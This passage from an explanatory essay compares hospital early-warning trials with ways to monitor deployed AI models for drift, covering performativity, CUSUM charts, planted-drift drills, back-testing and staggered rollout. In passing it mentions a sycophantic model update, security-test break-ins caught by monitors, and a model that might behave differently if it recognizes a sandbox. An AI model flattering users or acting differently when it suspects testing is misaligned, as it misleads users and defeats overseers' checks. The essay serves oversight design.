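| Bailey | 19,116 patients, randomized | Nurse manager | No difference |
| *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* | 571 patients, randomized | Response team | No difference |
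| Haegdorens | 69,656 patients, randomized | Ward nurses | No difference |
| Bedoya | 85,322 patients, before and after | The patient's nurse | No clear difference (deaths and transfers combined) |
| Escobar | 19 hospitals, staggered | Remote nurses, who screened it | 16% lower |
| Rossetti | 74 units, randomized | The whole care team, as an icon | 36% lower, by first event |

Screening alerts before they reach the ward may help, but it cannot fully explain why both systems succeeded, because CONCERN had no screening. Neither system interrupted nurses at the bedside, and both used more than vital signs. Both also aimed to warn early. Kaiser's system predicted deterioration over the next 12 hours, and CONCERN's developers say it can identify patients up to 42 hours sooner than other systems.

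Follow-up may matter as much as the alert. Kaiser paid people to check every warning and gave them time to do it, while the US nurses who ignored their NEWS alerts had other patients to look after. Scott and colleagues found a larger fall in deaths when hospitals introduced NEWS as part of a package, often with rules for calling a response team, than when they introduced the score alone. But most of those studies were weak, and the Belgian trial also tested a package. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one component. For an AI company, having a dedicated reviewer follow each alert until someone resolves it seems more likely to help than making the score slightly more accurate, though no trial has compared the two.

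### Why a working system can look inaccurate

When treatment prevents a collapse, a correct alert looks like a false alarm, which can make a score seem much less accurate than it is. Suppose 60 patients would collapse without treatment, and a score flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 60. The table shows what the hospital would record if treatment prevented different shares of those 40 collapses.

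| Share prevented | Collapses recorded | Apparent PPV | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40% | 67% |
| Half | 40 | 20% | 50% |
| Three-quarters | 30 | 10% | 33% |
| Nine-tenths | 24 | 4% | 17% |

The score is equally good in every row. In the last row it has helped to prevent 36 collapses, but a manager who looked only at its accuracy might well switch it off. Feng and colleagues write in their work on quality improvement that the more effective such a system is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade.

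The opposite error is also possible, because an alert can prompt a transfer to intensive care that is then counted as evidence that the alert was correct. Judging a score by transfers could therefore overstate its accuracy, while judging the same score by cardiac arrests could understate it.

The cleanest way to measure both accuracy and benefit is to hide the predictions for a random group of patients and compare their outcomes with those of other patients, but this withholds warnings that might help. Introducing the system to hospitals in stages avoids some of that difficulty, because hospitals still waiting for it can calculate its scores without acting on them.

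Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested another option, a CUSUM that uses only untreated patients, in simulations for *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (2024). ("Performativity" is their term for predictions that change the outcome they predict.) The software's simulated errors were largest among high-risk patients, and the researchers varied how much clinicians trusted it. When trust was high, clinicians treated most of the high-risk patients, which left few of them in the CUSUM's data, and it took longer to detect the errors.

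A rival method gives more weight to untreated patients who resemble treated ones. At the highest level of trust, it never detected the fault, even though the researchers had given it each patient's true probability of treatment. So the more closely staff follow a warning system, the harder it can be to tell when it has stopped working.

AI companies face the same problem. If a company withdraws an update after an alarm, the harm it feared never appears, and reviewers may think the alarm was false. Unlike doctors, the company can test what would have happened by running the withdrawn version on copies of the same requests, or by letting an agent carry out a blocked action in a sandbox. These tests won't show how real users would have reacted over several weeks, and a model might behave differently if it recognizes the sandbox.

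### Existing tests of drift monitoring

Researchers have tested whether monitoring detects drift, mostly in medical software or in models they had altered. In one simulation, Feng's group introduced a change in the relationship between patients' measurements and their later blood pressure. One new patient arrived at each step, the change began at step 30, and the control chart raised an alarm at step 35.

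Feng and colleagues also back-tested their method with their nausea software, using past records to see when it would have raised an alarm. The alarm came in late 2020, nearly a year after monitoring began. Several things changed at the hospital during that year, so nobody knows exactly when the predictions began to go wrong. The back-test therefore can't show how long the method took to detect the problem.

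Kaplan gave language models known amounts of harmful training to test which measurements respond to drift. Anthropic back-tested its monitors on real incidents by running them on transcripts of the security-test break-ins and counting the actions they would have flagged. Neither test measured how much harm a warning prevented.

### How to test for benefit

A company could start by measuring exposure, which is easier to count than harm:

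$$\text{exposure} = \text{users affected per day} \times (\text{days to detect} + \text{days to decide} + \text{days to correct})$$

Suppose a fault affects 20,000 users a day. If detection takes ten days, the decision takes two and the rollback takes one, the total exposure is 260,000 user-days. If the decision takes two weeks instead, the total is 500,000. Halving the detection time would then reduce exposure by 100,000 user-days, while returning to a two-day decision would reduce it by 240,000. A test that measures only detection time would not show the larger reduction from a faster decision.

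**Planted drift** can measure all three delays. On a secret date, someone outside the monitoring team starts mixing answers from a deliberately altered model into the stream that the monitors read. The altered model answers only stored requests, so no real user sees its output. The person running the test controls the exact size of the drift by choosing how many altered answers to mix in. If bad answers rise from 2% to 3% and the team scores 200 answers a day, a CUSUM should take about ten days on average to raise an alarm. If alarms repeatedly take 20 days, something in the system is not working as designed.

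The exercise should continue until someone with authority orders a rollback. It should also include periods with no planted fault, since reviewers who expect a drill may see drift where there is none. One drill gives only a rough estimate of a team's detection rate. If the team finds eight faults out of ten, its true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

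**Back-testing** runs a warning system on real past faults. The team settles its signals and triggers first, then applies them to stored data from before, during and after an incident. The main results are how many days sooner the alarm would have come and how many users a quick correction would have spared. For example, Claude Code's lower reasoning setting lasted 34 days. Detecting and reversing it in 13 days would have cut the exposure by about 60%. The team should also run the same triggers on quiet months to count false alarms.

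A back-test cannot show that anyone would have acted on an earlier alarm. Anthropic already knew that the lower setting made the model slightly less intelligent, and OpenAI launched its sycophantic update even though its testers were uneasy about it. An earlier alarm might not have changed either decision. Back-tests also leave out any incidents that nobody noticed.

**Staggered introduction** comes closest to measuring prevention. A company with many products could switch on the warning system for a few at a time, in random order, and compare users' exposure and confirmed harm between products with and without it. It would need to measure harm the same way in every product, for example by having people read an equal number of random sessions from each. Otherwise the monitored products would seem more harmful because the warning system would reveal harm that went unnoticed in the others.

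Such a trial would be difficult because the events are rare, as they were in MERIT. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in incidents, a company would need to observe about 250 of them, roughly 148 without the system and 104 with it. Differences between products would raise the required number. Most companies would have to count milder failures or compare exposure instead.

The trial could also underestimate the warning system's benefit when products share a model. If monitoring finds a fault in the chatbot and the developer fixes the underlying model, the coding agent improves too, even while it is still waiting for the warning system.

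A company could avoid this by randomizing alerts rather than products, much as the 571-patient trial did. For minor faults that affect a single product, software would send a random half of the alerts to reviewers at once and hold the other half for two days. The company could then compare how many users the faults in each group reached before someone corrected them. Alerts about serious harm would always go to reviewers immediately.
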